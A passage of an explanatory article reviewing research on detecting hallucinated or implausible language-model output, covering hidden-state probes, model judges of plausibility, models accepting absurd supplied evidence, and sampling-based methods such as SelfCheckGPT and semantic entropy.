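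|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The prediction from sentence probability barely changes between five hours and five years, presumably because the wording barely changes. The projections do much better, although 25% is still too high for staying awake for five years. Turning projections into percentages required human judgments of other events in the same collection, so the percentages don't come from the model alone.

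The researchers also tested whether the model uses these directions by adding one to its hidden states while it was writing. Given "Someone fed the child with a", Gemma-2-2B normally continued with phrases such as "spoon" or "bottle of milk". With the direction for impossible events added, its continuations included "new song" and "video game". Not every example worked this well, and Lepori and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary.

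### Classifiers trained on hidden states

Averaging differences is one way to find a direction. Another is to train a classifier, usually called a *probe*, on hidden states with known labels. The simplest kind computes

$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h} + b)$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is a hidden state and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$ until $p$ is high for the bad examples and low for the good ones. The language model itself stays the same.

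*When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) tested this on contradictions and paradoxes with Gemma 3 4B. The 85 test sentences came from 17 cases, such as a figure that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle, and each case included one coherent sentence for comparison. When asked to classify the sentences, the model labeled 58 of them paradoxes, including 8 of the 17 coherent ones. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each group) was 0.67 when its answers were reduced to coherent or not coherent. Guessing would give 0.5.

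A probe on the hidden state just before the answer reached 0.79, while classifiers given only the sentence's words or length reached at most 0.54. The hidden state evidently contained information that the model did not fully use in its answer. But Lee wrote all the coherent sentences as comparisons, so the two groups may differ in other ways. Lee does not claim to have found a concept of impossibility.

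Researchers train probes on true and false answers to catch plausible falsehoods, such as a wrong year for a dissertation. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to find fabricated names, dates and citations in long answers.

The labels came from Claude 4 Sonnet, which searched the web for each name, date or citation and marked whether it found support. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. Obeso and colleagues also planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The labelling system found 81% of the errors but also rejected 16% of the unchanged details. Details were labelled as hallucinated when the search found too little information to decide, so some of them may be true but obscure.

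The probe scores every token as the model writes it, and a name or date gets the highest score of any of its tokens. An average could hide one wrong token among several correct ones, as in "born in 2002", where only the last token might be wrong. Obeso and colleagues also built a stronger version using LoRA, a technique that trains small additions to the language model's weights. These additions can change what the model writes, but an extra penalty during training kept the change very small with little loss in detection.

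The table compares both versions with two uncertainty measures on Llama-3.3-70B. Perplexity measures how unlikely the model's tokens were under its own probabilities, and semantic entropy measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning. All figures are AUROC values.

| Test data | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
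| Long medical answers | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes' advantage is largest on long answers. The results on medical and mathematical questions are also encouraging, because the probes were not trained on either kind and the mathematics problems contain no names or citations to check. But on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, a simple measure of uncertainty about the next token beat the simple probe on trivia, 0.94 to 0.92.

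Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, found a similar pattern in three models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. They use "confabulation" for any fluent but incorrect content. One of their probes averages the hidden states of several tokens, chosen by how uncertain the model was at each. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, this probe reached an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.76. The average log-probability of the answer's tokens scored only 0.55 to 0.60, perhaps because models also assign high probability to misconceptions that many people repeat. On trivia questions the two methods performed about equally well, and for one model the log-probability was slightly better (0.774 to 0.765).

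Log-probabilities and similar measures are also less reliable when the prompt contains a falsehood. Zhou and colleagues had a language model write misleading passages for questions from two standard datasets. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B read that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 US presidential election. It then named him as president, with higher token scores than it had given to "Joe Biden" without the passage. On questions that models mostly answered correctly until they saw a misleading passage, measured uncertainty tended to fall when the answers became wrong, probably because the wrong answer fits the passage. Zhou and colleagues compared their probes on other question sets, so it remains unclear how well a probe would catch these errors.

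### Where probes fail

A probe can only learn the kind of error that its labels mark. Obeso and colleagues point out that many false statements wrongly connect real things. For example, an answer may say that two real people were married when they never met, but neither name is invented. Their labelling system sometimes marked the whole phrase in such cases, but the method is not designed for them.

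Probes also transfer better from long answers to short ones than the reverse. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained on long answers came within 0.05 AUROC of specialised probes on short answers. Probes trained on short answers stayed about 0.10 behind specialised probes on long answers, however many short examples the researchers added. This is inconvenient because short answers take much less work to label, and many earlier studies used only those.

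A probe with a good AUROC can still miss many errors. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the supported details, the LoRA probe caught 72% of the hallucinated ones in Llama-3.3-70B's long factual answers. Obeso and colleagues also used a probe to make the model stop and abstain as soon as any token scored too high. Without the probe, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of the questions in SimpleQA and got fewer than 30% of those right. With the probe, it got a larger share of its attempts right, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers. Obeso and colleagues conclude that the method isn't ready for practical use.

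Some of the high scores in other studies may reflect differences in wording between correct and hallucinated answers rather than detection. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detectors on six datasets and found that four of the datasets, in the form used, put both answers in the prompt, which lets a detector pick up these differences. On one of the four, HaluEval, a simple comparison of the words in the two answers reached an AUROC of 0.98 without using a language model's internals. Some detectors scored between 0.85 and 1.00 on such data but fell to near chance without that shortcut.

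In the other two datasets, models answered freely. On HaluBench, which covers questions from several fields, two probes trained on labelled examples reached about 0.91, while methods that needed no labels stayed near chance. SAPLMA, a probe from 2023, did about as well as Hussain and Kantarcioglu's new one. An automated judge supplied the labels, so the probes may have learned some of the judge's tendencies along with real signs of error.

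No detector scored above 0.57 on RAGTruth, where models answer from supplied passages and human experts mark the unsupported parts. This is the most worrying result for probes because many commercial systems also answer from supplied passages. However, Hussain and Kantarcioglu ran the full set of detectors on only one model, Llama-3.3-70B, and tested them on only about 100 of the 500 RAGTruth answers. Their own probe averages hidden states over the whole answer, which could make a short unsupported phrase hard to detect. A detector that scores individual tokens might do better, but it would need testing on the same data.

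### Newer and closed models

Much of this evidence comes from small open models. Michaelov and colleagues tested models with up to 14 billion parameters, and Lepori and colleagues tested models with up to 13 billion. The Pythia results suggest that scale alone will not fix the problems with sentence probability, while Lepori and colleagues' results suggest that larger models have clearer internal distinctions. Neither trend is certain to continue in much larger models, or in models trained to reason at length before answering.

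Hussain and Kantarcioglu ran the two successful probes on twelve models, including the newer open models Qwen3, Gemma 3 and versions of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The average AUROC on HaluBench was 0.88. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) also reports that simple probes can separate truthful from hallucinated answers, mainly in the middle and later layers. But its three models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters and were compressed to run on consumer hardware. It also used four datasets, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that wording can reveal the label in two of them, HaluEval and TruthfulQA.

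Outsiders cannot read the hidden states of closed models such as Claude, but they can give the finished text to an open model and apply a probe to that model's hidden states. Obeso and colleagues tested this with five open models, and AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when they probed the model that wrote the text. All the probes did worse on text from larger models. The researchers suspect that a smaller model sometimes has not learned enough to recognise a correct statement. The small difference in AUROC also suggests that the probes respond mostly to the text and how well it fits what the reading model has learned, and much less to the uncertainty of the model that wrote it.

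*Grounding Probes* (2026) extends the approach to text from two closed models. Each probe works with only one reading model, one layer and one level of numerical precision, so a different reader requires a new probe. Recomputing the hidden states takes less than an hour on a single data-centre chip. The paper does not compare its probes with probes on the writing model's own hidden states, which outsiders cannot access for the two closed models.

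## Can a human or a model spot an implausible answer by reading it?

Outsiders often have only the finished answer, without the probabilities or hidden states behind it. A person or a second language model can still judge whether the answer makes sense, using the text and background knowledge. That is enough to reject the freezer cake, since it is common knowledge what a freezer does to food, but it helps little with the invented dissertations, which all sound like something Adam Kalai could have written.

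### Two ways to build a model judge

Developers can train a model specifically to score plausibility. They collect statements labelled correct or incorrect, then train the model to score the correct ones high and the incorrect ones low. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) built an early example, Vera, which estimates the plausibility of commonsense statements. Such a model returns a number, so developers can easily apply a threshold to it.

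A developer can instead prompt a general-purpose model to judge whether the answer is plausible. This needs no training data, and the developer can change the standard by editing the instructions. The output can also include an explanation, not just a score. But the verdict is itself generated text, so it may depend on how the developer words the question.

In *Log probabilities are a reliable estimate of semantic plausibility* (2024), Kauf, Chersoni and colleagues found that sentence probability was a better guide to plausibility than a model's answers to direct questions about it. But Michaelov and colleagues later showed that sentence probability can favour an impossible sentence whose words are on topic. Small models can still be poor judges of plausibility, as Lee found with Gemma 3 4B.

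The best recent models do much better when asked directly, at least on simple events.

### Judges that match human raters

Baghel and colleagues developed STRIVE to produce sentences for psychology experiments. One model writes four sentences that differ only in who performs the action, as in the football scene with the goalkeeper and the ballerina. Another model, or the same one with different instructions, then checks whether each sentence has the intended level of plausibility.

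For each sentence, the judge must make the strongest case that the person belongs one grade higher, and then that the person belongs one grade lower. It approves the sentence only if both cases are clearly weaker than the case for the intended grade. For "somewhat implausible" sentences, it also compares the person with the one in the clearly plausible version. If the two people share fewer than two of five features (field of work, setting, tools, the kind of thing they handle and their physical movements), the judge moves the sentence to "clearly implausible".

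Eight undergraduate researchers in psycholinguistics rated 120 of the sentences on the same four grades, which gave 960 ratings. Baghel and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches that two raters would get by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of sentences on which two raters chose the same grade, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. The average was 0.529 between two people and 0.530 between a person and GPT-5.1 set to high reasoning effort. If raters used all four grades equally often, chance agreement would be 25%, and both values would mean that two raters chose the same grade for about 65% of sentences.

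Most of the disagreements were probably between neighbouring grades. A weighted version of kappa counts a disagreement more heavily the further apart the two grades are. By that measure, average agreement was 0.806 between two people and 0.821 between GPT-5.1 and a person.

A model counted as a substitute for a human rater if it agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with each other, meaning that its average kappa was at most 0.05 lower, with 95% confidence. Of the six models tested, only GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed. More reasoning generally improved agreement, yet Sonnet passed with its built-in thinking mode switched off. The instructions still required it to argue for the neighbouring grades, so it did more than read an answer and give a grade.

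This is a clear improvement on the 2024 results, but the two studies aren't directly comparable. Baghel and colleagues did not test sentence probability on their sentences, so their results don't show that asking a model now works better than using sentence probability. They also wrote their instructions for this one task and refined them on trial sentences, so a developer who just asks "Is this plausible?" may get worse results.

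The sentences also cover a fairly narrow kind of implausibility. A ballerina can catch a football, and the sentence is odd only because she seldom has a reason to do it on a football pitch. Agreement on who usually does what does not show how well the same judges would catch a violation of physics or one absurd step in a long answer.

### Where people themselves disagree

The best judge graded only 57% of the somewhat implausible sentences correctly. That is well above the 25% expected from guessing among four grades, but a reader might most want a second opinion on these sentences. The human ratings may help explain why they are difficult. The table gives the average rating for each grade, from 1 for clearly plausible to 4 for clearly implausible. Each average covers 30 sentences, so the person in the middle column is only an example.

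| Intended grade | Example | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly plausible | Goalkeeper | 1.21 |
| Somewhat plausible | Referee | 1.89 |
| Somewhat implausible | Hockey player | 2.58 |
| Clearly implausible | Ballerina | 3.86 |

The differences between neighbouring grades were all statistically reliable, so people perceive the gradient. But the average rating for the somewhat implausible sentences was barely above 2.5, the midpoint of the scale, and ratings for this grade varied the most. Some raters must have put some of these sentences on the plausible side. The sample also included sets that the model judge had marked as failing, so some sentences may not have fitted their intended grade.

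Disagreement among readers limits how accurate any detector can be when it is scored against their judgments. If six out of ten readers call a sentence implausible and four call it plausible, a detector that labels it implausible will agree with a randomly chosen reader 60% of the time. No detector can do better on that sentence, because either label contradicts at least four of the ten readers.

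The measured accuracy of a plausibility judge depends heavily on its test set. A mediocre judge tested on easy cases can score higher than an excellent judge tested on hard ones. Labels from a single annotator make the score even less reliable, because it then partly measures how well the judge reproduces one person's opinions.

For borderline answers, it would make more sense to predict what share of readers would object. Lepori and colleagues did something similar, using hidden states to estimate how many people would call an event possible. A developer who needs a yes-or-no flag can reserve it for clearly implausible answers, where people mostly agree.

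### Using a judge's feedback to fix the text

A judge's feedback can also guide revision. In STRIVE, the judge marks the sentences that failed and gives brief reasons, and the writing model revises them, for up to three rounds. Baghel and colleagues gave a set their top rating only if all four grades were right, the scene worked and the four people would look different in a photograph. The table shows how often each of two judges gave that rating to two models' sets.

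| Writing model | Judge | First version | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.1 | 28.3% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3-30B | 51.7% | 41.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.1 | 28.3% | 74.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3-30B | 51.7% | 56.4% |

GPT-5.1 rated the sets far better after revision, but Qwen3-30B rated GPT-5.1's own sets worse and Sonnet's only slightly better. The feedback on these sets apparently came from the GPT-5.1 judge, so the revisions may have suited that judge's standards more than they improved the sentences.

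A less worrying explanation is that Qwen3-30B's verdicts may be worse, since it did not pass the test of agreement with human raters. The rating also depends on how different people would look in a photograph, and the human raters agreed poorly about that. If only the four plausibility grades are counted, the share of GPT-5.1's sets with every grade right rose from 51.7% to 86.7%, though GPT-5.1 was again the judge. Because GPT-5.1 also supplied the feedback, its higher scores are weak evidence that the text got better. Human ratings of the same sets before and after revision would show how much of the improvement is real.

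### Judges with a list of known errors

A human or model that doesn't already know the facts has little reason to question a false answer if nothing in it looks odd. *MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) gives examples of such errors. Martin Monperrus, a software engineering researcher, asked roughly thirty models for his biography and marked the mistakes himself. GPT-4 gave his year of birth as 1978 instead of 1981. Several models dated his doctorate to 2007 or 2009 instead of 2008. Others gave the wrong subject for his dissertation, such as genetic algorithms or debugging.

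Thirteen of the models made no factual errors, so mistakes of this kind are avoidable. But one person's biography is a very small test, and a short or cautious reply makes fewer claims that could be wrong.

Monperrus then tested whether models could do the marking. Each judge received a biography and a list of the false statements that he had already found across all the models, and had to say which ones appeared in the text. He measured success with the F1 score, which combines *precision*, the share of flagged statements that really were errors, and *recall*, the share of errors that the judge found:

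$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A perfect judge scores 1. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.29, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.81 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.93.

Even the best of these numbers came from judges who were matching text against a list of known errors. As Monperrus points out, this method cannot find an error that is missing from the list. Gemini 3 Pro made four factual mistakes when it wrote the biography itself, so it can hardly have known all the correct facts. Its score shows that it reads carefully, but not how many errors it would have caught without the list, which someone reading an unfamiliar biography would not have.

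### When the supplied evidence is absurd

A reference helps only if it is correct. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model reads medical evidence that makes no sense.

They began with 203 questions about whether one treatment works better than another. Each came with reports of *randomised controlled trials*, experiments that assign patients to treatments by chance, and with an answer from medical experts. Mo and colleagues then replaced the treatment throughout the question and the reports, and left everything else unchanged. A trial of a blood-pressure drug could thus become a trial of a toaster. They used four kinds of replacement:

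- made-up words, such as "blirbex"
- real but usually unsuitable treatments, such as penicillin or insulin
- everyday objects, such as a bowling ball or a SIM card
- toxic or illegal substances, such as mustard gas or heroin

This produced 809 altered questions. Nine models answered them with and without the trial reports, either in their own words or by choosing "higher", "lower", "no difference" or "uncertain". In some runs, the researchers told the model to be sceptical or to answer as an experienced clinician.

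Without the reports, the models chose "uncertain" more often for the altered treatments than for the real ones. With the reports, they rarely chose "uncertain" and answered much as they had for the original questions. Asking for a clinician's view made no difference. Asking for scepticism helped somewhat, but each model's rate of "uncertain" answers was still, on average, less than 13 percentage points higher for altered treatments than for the originals. Larger models were no more sensitive to the change than small ones, nor were reasoning models or a model with extra medical training.

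The made-up word "Blirbex" could be the name of a new drug, so it is reasonable to take a trial of it at face value. Mustard gas is clearly not a new drug, yet models given the trial reports treated the two in largely the same way.

Mo and colleagues also looked for signs of doubt in the reasoning the models wrote before answering. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sort the responses into three groups, and its labels were 90% accurate on a sample of 70. In one response, the model wrote that cocaine would not be part of an HIV treatment and questioned the article. Open objections like this mostly appeared in fewer than 20% of responses without the reports and in almost none with them.

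A second group of responses mentioned something odd but explained it away. One suggested that "SIM card" might mean a "flat, possibly absorbable or minimal space-occupying material". When the model had no reports to read, this group often made up more than 80% of responses about everyday objects, but the share fell sharply when reports were provided. The third group mentioned no problem. One response proposed subtracting the result for the standard treatment from the result for the "ladder" group. For toxic substances with supporting reports, this group made up as much as 80% of responses.

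The hidden states of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, suggest how the evidence in a report can override a word's usual meaning. Mo and colleagues trained a probe to tell everyday objects from real treatments, and applied it to each mention of "toaster" in the altered reports. After about six mentions, the probe consistently classified the toaster as a treatment. This did not happen when the researchers scattered the word through unrelated medical sentences, so medical vocabulary alone was not responsible. This is a case study of one word in one small model, but it fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that models can become more confident in a wrong answer after reading a false passage.

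Two remedies helped only slightly in tests on two small models. In one, Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the reports for implausible or dangerous content, and the answering model received its warnings along with the reports. In the other, the model first answered from its own knowledge and then saw that answer next to the reports. Both remedies produced more signs of doubt in the reasoning and slightly more uncertainty, but the models still tended to accept the reports and follow their logic.

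The questions asked what the supplied studies showed, so an accurate summary of an absurd study is arguably a correct answer, and giving one does not mean that a model would itself endorse toasters as medicine. Mo and colleagues acknowledge that models should usually stick to the material they are given, and do not claim to know exactly when models should depart from it. Their experiment tested whether a model objects without being asked while doing another task. A judge told to look only for absurd claims might do considerably better. The two closed models tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, were also the lighter versions in their families, so stronger models may behave differently.

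Asking a separate judge about the claim without showing it the evidence may help, but the models' answers without the reports are only partly encouraging. Many of the "uncertain" answers seem to reflect a lack of studies, and did not identify the treatment as poisonous. When the models answered in their own words, they were less likely to express uncertainty, and some gave plausible-sounding explanations for the effects of toxic treatments.

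### Doubting, checking and relying

The human raters in STRIVE easily recognised clearly implausible events, but their only task was to rate plausibility. Someone who asks a chatbot about a symptom or a purchase has a different goal, and may be no more likely to catch an implausible claim than a model summarising trials.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations In Organization-Backed AI Advisors*, review research on people in that situation. They separate three things that studies often confuse. *Skepticism* is recognising that an answer is wrong or may need checking, *verification* is checking it against one or more sources, and *reliance* is using it in a decision.

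Doubting an answer does not always lead a reader to check it or reject it. A cook who reads the freezer recipe will probably doubt it and ignore it without checking anything. A busy reader may doubt a drug dose and use it anyway. Someone else may routinely check every dose, including those that look fine. Only routine checking offers much protection against plausible falsehoods, because a reader who waits for something odd before checking will not check a birth year that is off by three years.

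Communication scientists at Radboud University found that users rate an eloquent chatbot that gives incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gives correct answers, according to the university's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*. Users may have missed the errors, or they may have noticed some but liked the chatbot's style enough to overlook them. The two chatbots differed in both style and accuracy, so the equal ratings don't show which explanation is right. They also don't show whether anyone would have acted on the wrong answers.

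*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an American experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which 477 people thought they were testing a new health assistant. Each person submitted a question from a prepared selection and got an incorrect answer, written in either a more or a less conversational style. People who got the more conversational version were more likely to find the information credible.

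A friendlier style made even claims that Liao calls ridiculous more credible, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. A reader with ordinary medical knowledge knows enough to object to that claim. The result does not show that most participants believed it. Because everyone got a wrong answer, the experiment measures how easily people accept falsehoods and cannot show how well they tell good answers from bad ones.

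The effect of style may vary, and politeness may even help. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, gave people a difficult quiz and found that a polite chatbot made them less susceptible to its errors. Fluency, chattiness and politeness are different qualities, and rating a chatbot highly is a different outcome from accepting a particular wrong answer, so it would be premature to conclude that a friendlier chatbot always makes people less critical.

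Liao and Sundar also tested whether people would become more critical if they could check the answer. They compared a small warning icon, an optional button for checking the answer, a button users had to click before continuing, and no verification feature. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button to check the answer, and they were also less likely to accept the false claims as accurate.

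Nearly half of the participants clicked the button to check the answer when doing so was optional. These participants may have been more sceptical to begin with, which could explain some of the difference. The compulsory version avoids that problem because everyone has to click. In both versions, the button encourages a closer reading and also shows users whether evidence supports the answer, which they cannot learn from the text alone.

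## Does asking again reveal a fabricated answer?

A user who can't check an answer against another source can still ask the question again. Suppose a chatbot says a researcher finished her doctorate in 2008. If the model's training text often gives that year for her doctorate, the chatbot will probably answer 2008 every time. If the model never learned the year, 2008 was a guess, and the next answers may be 2005 and 2011. All three years are plausible, but at most one of them can be right.

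Researchers collect the repeated answers, called samples, at a temperature well above zero, because near zero a model would nearly always give the same answer, even when guessing. The basic method needs only the text of the answers, so it also works on closed models.

### Checking each sentence against new versions

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, tested this idea on GPT-3. The model wrote 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and then 20 more versions of each at a temperature of 1. The researchers scored each sentence $i$ of the original passage by the share of the $N$ new versions that failed to support it:

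$$S(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} x_i^n$$

The value $x_i^n$ is 0 if version $n$ supports the sentence, 1 if it doesn't, and 0.5 if the check gives no clear result. A sentence scores 0.75 if 15 of the 20 versions don't support it and the other 5 do.

Manakul and colleagues compared five ways of checking whether a new version of the passage supported a sentence. Asking a language model worked best, and a small model trained to recognise contradictions was nearly as good. Of the other three, one measured how similar the sentences were, one turned the passage into multiple-choice questions, and one looked for words that rarely appeared in the new versions.

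Human annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The researchers measured detection by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the average precision over all thresholds. Random flagging would score 73%, the share of sentences with errors. The language-model check scored 93%, and the best measure based on GPT-3's own token probabilities scored 88%.

A harder test was to find the completely fabricated sentences in passages that were not entirely fabricated. The language-model check scored 53% on this, compared with 39% for token probabilities and 30% for random flagging. Using the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article for comparison instead of the new versions raised the score to 65%, so a reliable record is the better comparison when one exists.

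The language-model check also treats sentences that the new versions leave out the same as sentences they contradict, so a true but minor detail may look invented. The scores are now mostly of historical interest because GPT-3 made far more errors than recent models.

### Semantic entropy, step by step

Two samples can give the same answer in different words, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and a method that compares only wording would count them as disagreeing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* by grouping the samples by meaning before measuring how much the answers vary.

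The model answers the same question ten times at a temperature of 1 and once at 0.1. The researchers treat the answer at 0.1 as the model's best answer and check whether it is correct.

A second model then sorts the ten samples into groups. In the context of the question, two answers belong to the same group if each *entails* the other, meaning that each must be true if the other is. For example, "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" belong together as answers to "What is the capital of France?" The program takes the samples one at a time, compares each with one member of every existing group, and starts a new group if none matches. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to judge entailment because its judgments agreed well with people's.

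The last step is to calculate the entropy of the groups:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the samples in group $i$. This is the "discrete" version of the method, which needs only the text of the answers. The standard version weights each answer by its token probabilities, and the two performed about equally well.

Suppose that six of the ten answers date the doctorate to 2008, three to 2007 and one to 2009. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so

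$$H = -(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90$$

| Ten answers | Sizes of the groups | $H$ |
|---|---|---|
| All have the same meaning | 10 | 0 |
| One differs from the rest | 9, 1 | 0.33 |
| Three different years | 6, 3, 1 | 0.90 |
| All have different meanings | Ten groups of 1 | 2.30 |

A detector with a threshold of 0.5 would flag the question about the doctorate, which has an entropy of 0.90. That would be a useful warning if the right year were 2007 and a false alarm if the chatbot's answer, 2008, were correct. The entropy is the same in both cases because it depends only on the sizes of the groups, not on which group is right.

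Ten identical wrong answers have a semantic entropy of 0, the same as ten identical correct ones, so the measure does not detect the error. It also doesn't measure whether an answer makes sense. If a model recommended baking a cake in the freezer ten times out of ten, the semantic entropy would still be 0.

### How well semantic entropy worked

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, real search queries and elementary mathematics. They left out the source passages that came with some questions because the models would otherwise have made too few mistakes to study. The AUROC values are averages over all 30 combinations of model and question set.

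| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true, after showing it the samples | 0.698 |
| Entropy of the wordings, without grouping | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on hidden states | 0.687 |

Grouping answers by meaning accounts for the difference between 0.691 and 0.790. But semantic entropy is no longer clearly the best choice, because the probes Obeso and colleagues trained did better on the newer Llama-3.3-70B, especially on long answers.

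Long answers are difficult to compare because two biographies can differ just by covering different parts of a life. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split 21 biographies by GPT-4 into 150 factual claims and had a language model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 answered each question three times. The researchers calculated the entropy of these answers together with the original claim, then averaged it over each claim's questions. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

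The method can also put answers that agree into separate groups. One model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year, but not vice versa, so the method separated the answers and raised a false alarm. Questions with many good answers cause a similar problem. Someone who asks for a museum plan three times may get three different plans that all work.

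Farquhar and colleagues call the errors they want to detect *confabulations*, meaning answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. In their example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes correctly answers KRAS G12C and sometimes answers KRAS G12D. They explicitly exclude errors a model makes consistently, such as repeating a common misconception it learned, and do not claim to detect them.

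### The cost of asking again

Generating ten samples takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating one, and the comparisons add to that. The grouping program compares only nine pairs if all ten samples mean the same, but if all ten differ in meaning, it compares 45 pairs, which takes up to 90 entailment checks. SelfCheckGPT can need even more checks, since its passages had about eight sentences each and comparing every sentence with 20 new versions took about 160 calls to a language model. But fewer samples may be enough. With four versions instead of 20, the correlation between the passage scores and human judgments fell only from 0.78 to 0.76.

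A method that needs only one answer would be much cheaper. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, calculate the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities at every position in a single answer. They take the mean of these values, $\bar{h}$, and the highest one, $h_{\max}$, and compare both with token entropies from sound answers:

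$$\text{CES} = \sqrt{\hat{F}_0(\bar{h}) \cdot \hat{F}_0(h_{\max})}$$

Here $\hat{F}_0(h)$ is the share of tokens in the sound answers with an entropy of at most $h$. If the mean entropy is at the 70th percentile of those tokens and the maximum is at the 98th, the score is $\sqrt{0.70 \times 0.98} \approx 0.83$. The score includes the maximum because the mean alone can hide one very uncertain token.

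Villani and colleagues ran experiments with ten models and eight question sets, and report that their method was statistically indistinguishable from methods that use several samples. That doesn't prove the two are equally accurate, but it makes the extra computation for sampling harder to justify when token probabilities are available. When they aren't, sampling still works. Neither approach is likely to catch an error about which the model shows no uncertainty.

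### Errors that the model repeats with confidence

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, looked for confident errors on questions that a model can answer correctly. They used two large sets of factual questions and mainly tested Llama, Mistral and Gemma models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered every question six times, and the researchers counted the answer as known only if all six attempts were correct. The models knew about two thirds of the answers in one set and a third in the other. They gave a mixture of right and wrong answers to fewer than 6% of the questions.

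The researchers then put the known questions into other prompts. Some were ordinary requests for help or instructions to be accurate, while others gave the model a persona or included deliberate typing errors. With these prompts, the models answered 3% to 14% of the known questions incorrectly. Llama had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful and meticulously accurate responses.

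Models made many of these errors with high certainty. Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, its lead over the next most likely token, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones. Between 9% and 43% of the errors still counted as certain, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. For the versions of the models trained to follow instructions, the range was 15% to 31% when certainty was measured by semantic entropy.

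These percentages cover only errors on known facts, so they don't measure how common confident errors are overall. But they show that measuring uncertainty can miss errors even when the model has the right information. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma model was at least as certain of its errors as the 9-billion-parameter one. Instruction training made Mistral's token probabilities less informative. About a fifth of the original model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the instruction-trained model's errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

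Errors made with high certainty were more likely than other errors to recur on the same questions when the prompt changed. On one set of questions, high-certainty errors, as measured by semantic entropy, overlapped by 13% to 27% between prompt styles, compared with 4% to 10% for errors picked at random. But most high-certainty errors did not recur under another style. Repeating the prompt about Greenland might bring back the Arctic fox every time, even though a plainer prompt had produced the polar bear six times out of six.

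### Changing the wording of the question

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Hazel Kim and colleagues use rewording to classify errors. They reserve "hallucination" for confident wrong answers, and count an answer as confident unless it explicitly expresses uncertainty, as in "I don't know" or "I am not sure but maybe ...".

To find out how others use the term "hallucination", Kim and colleagues examined 91 papers with the word in their titles from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Another 40% included any factual error, 21% meant output unfaithful to a source, and 4% meant inconsistent output. Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 researchers who had first-authored papers on hallucination. All but one said researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work did so. Nineteen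 considered it important whether a model lacks a fact or misapplies one it has.

Rewording is a way to investigate that difference. Kim and colleagues start with a question that the model has answered incorrectly and give the model 30 paraphrases of it, none of which adds a hint. They combine these with three instructions that ask for a short answer and with five sampling settings. In a second version of the test, they add an instruction that invites the model to say "I don't know" if it is uncertain. Each question then gets one of three labels:

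- A *recoverable error* has at least one correct answer among all these attempts.
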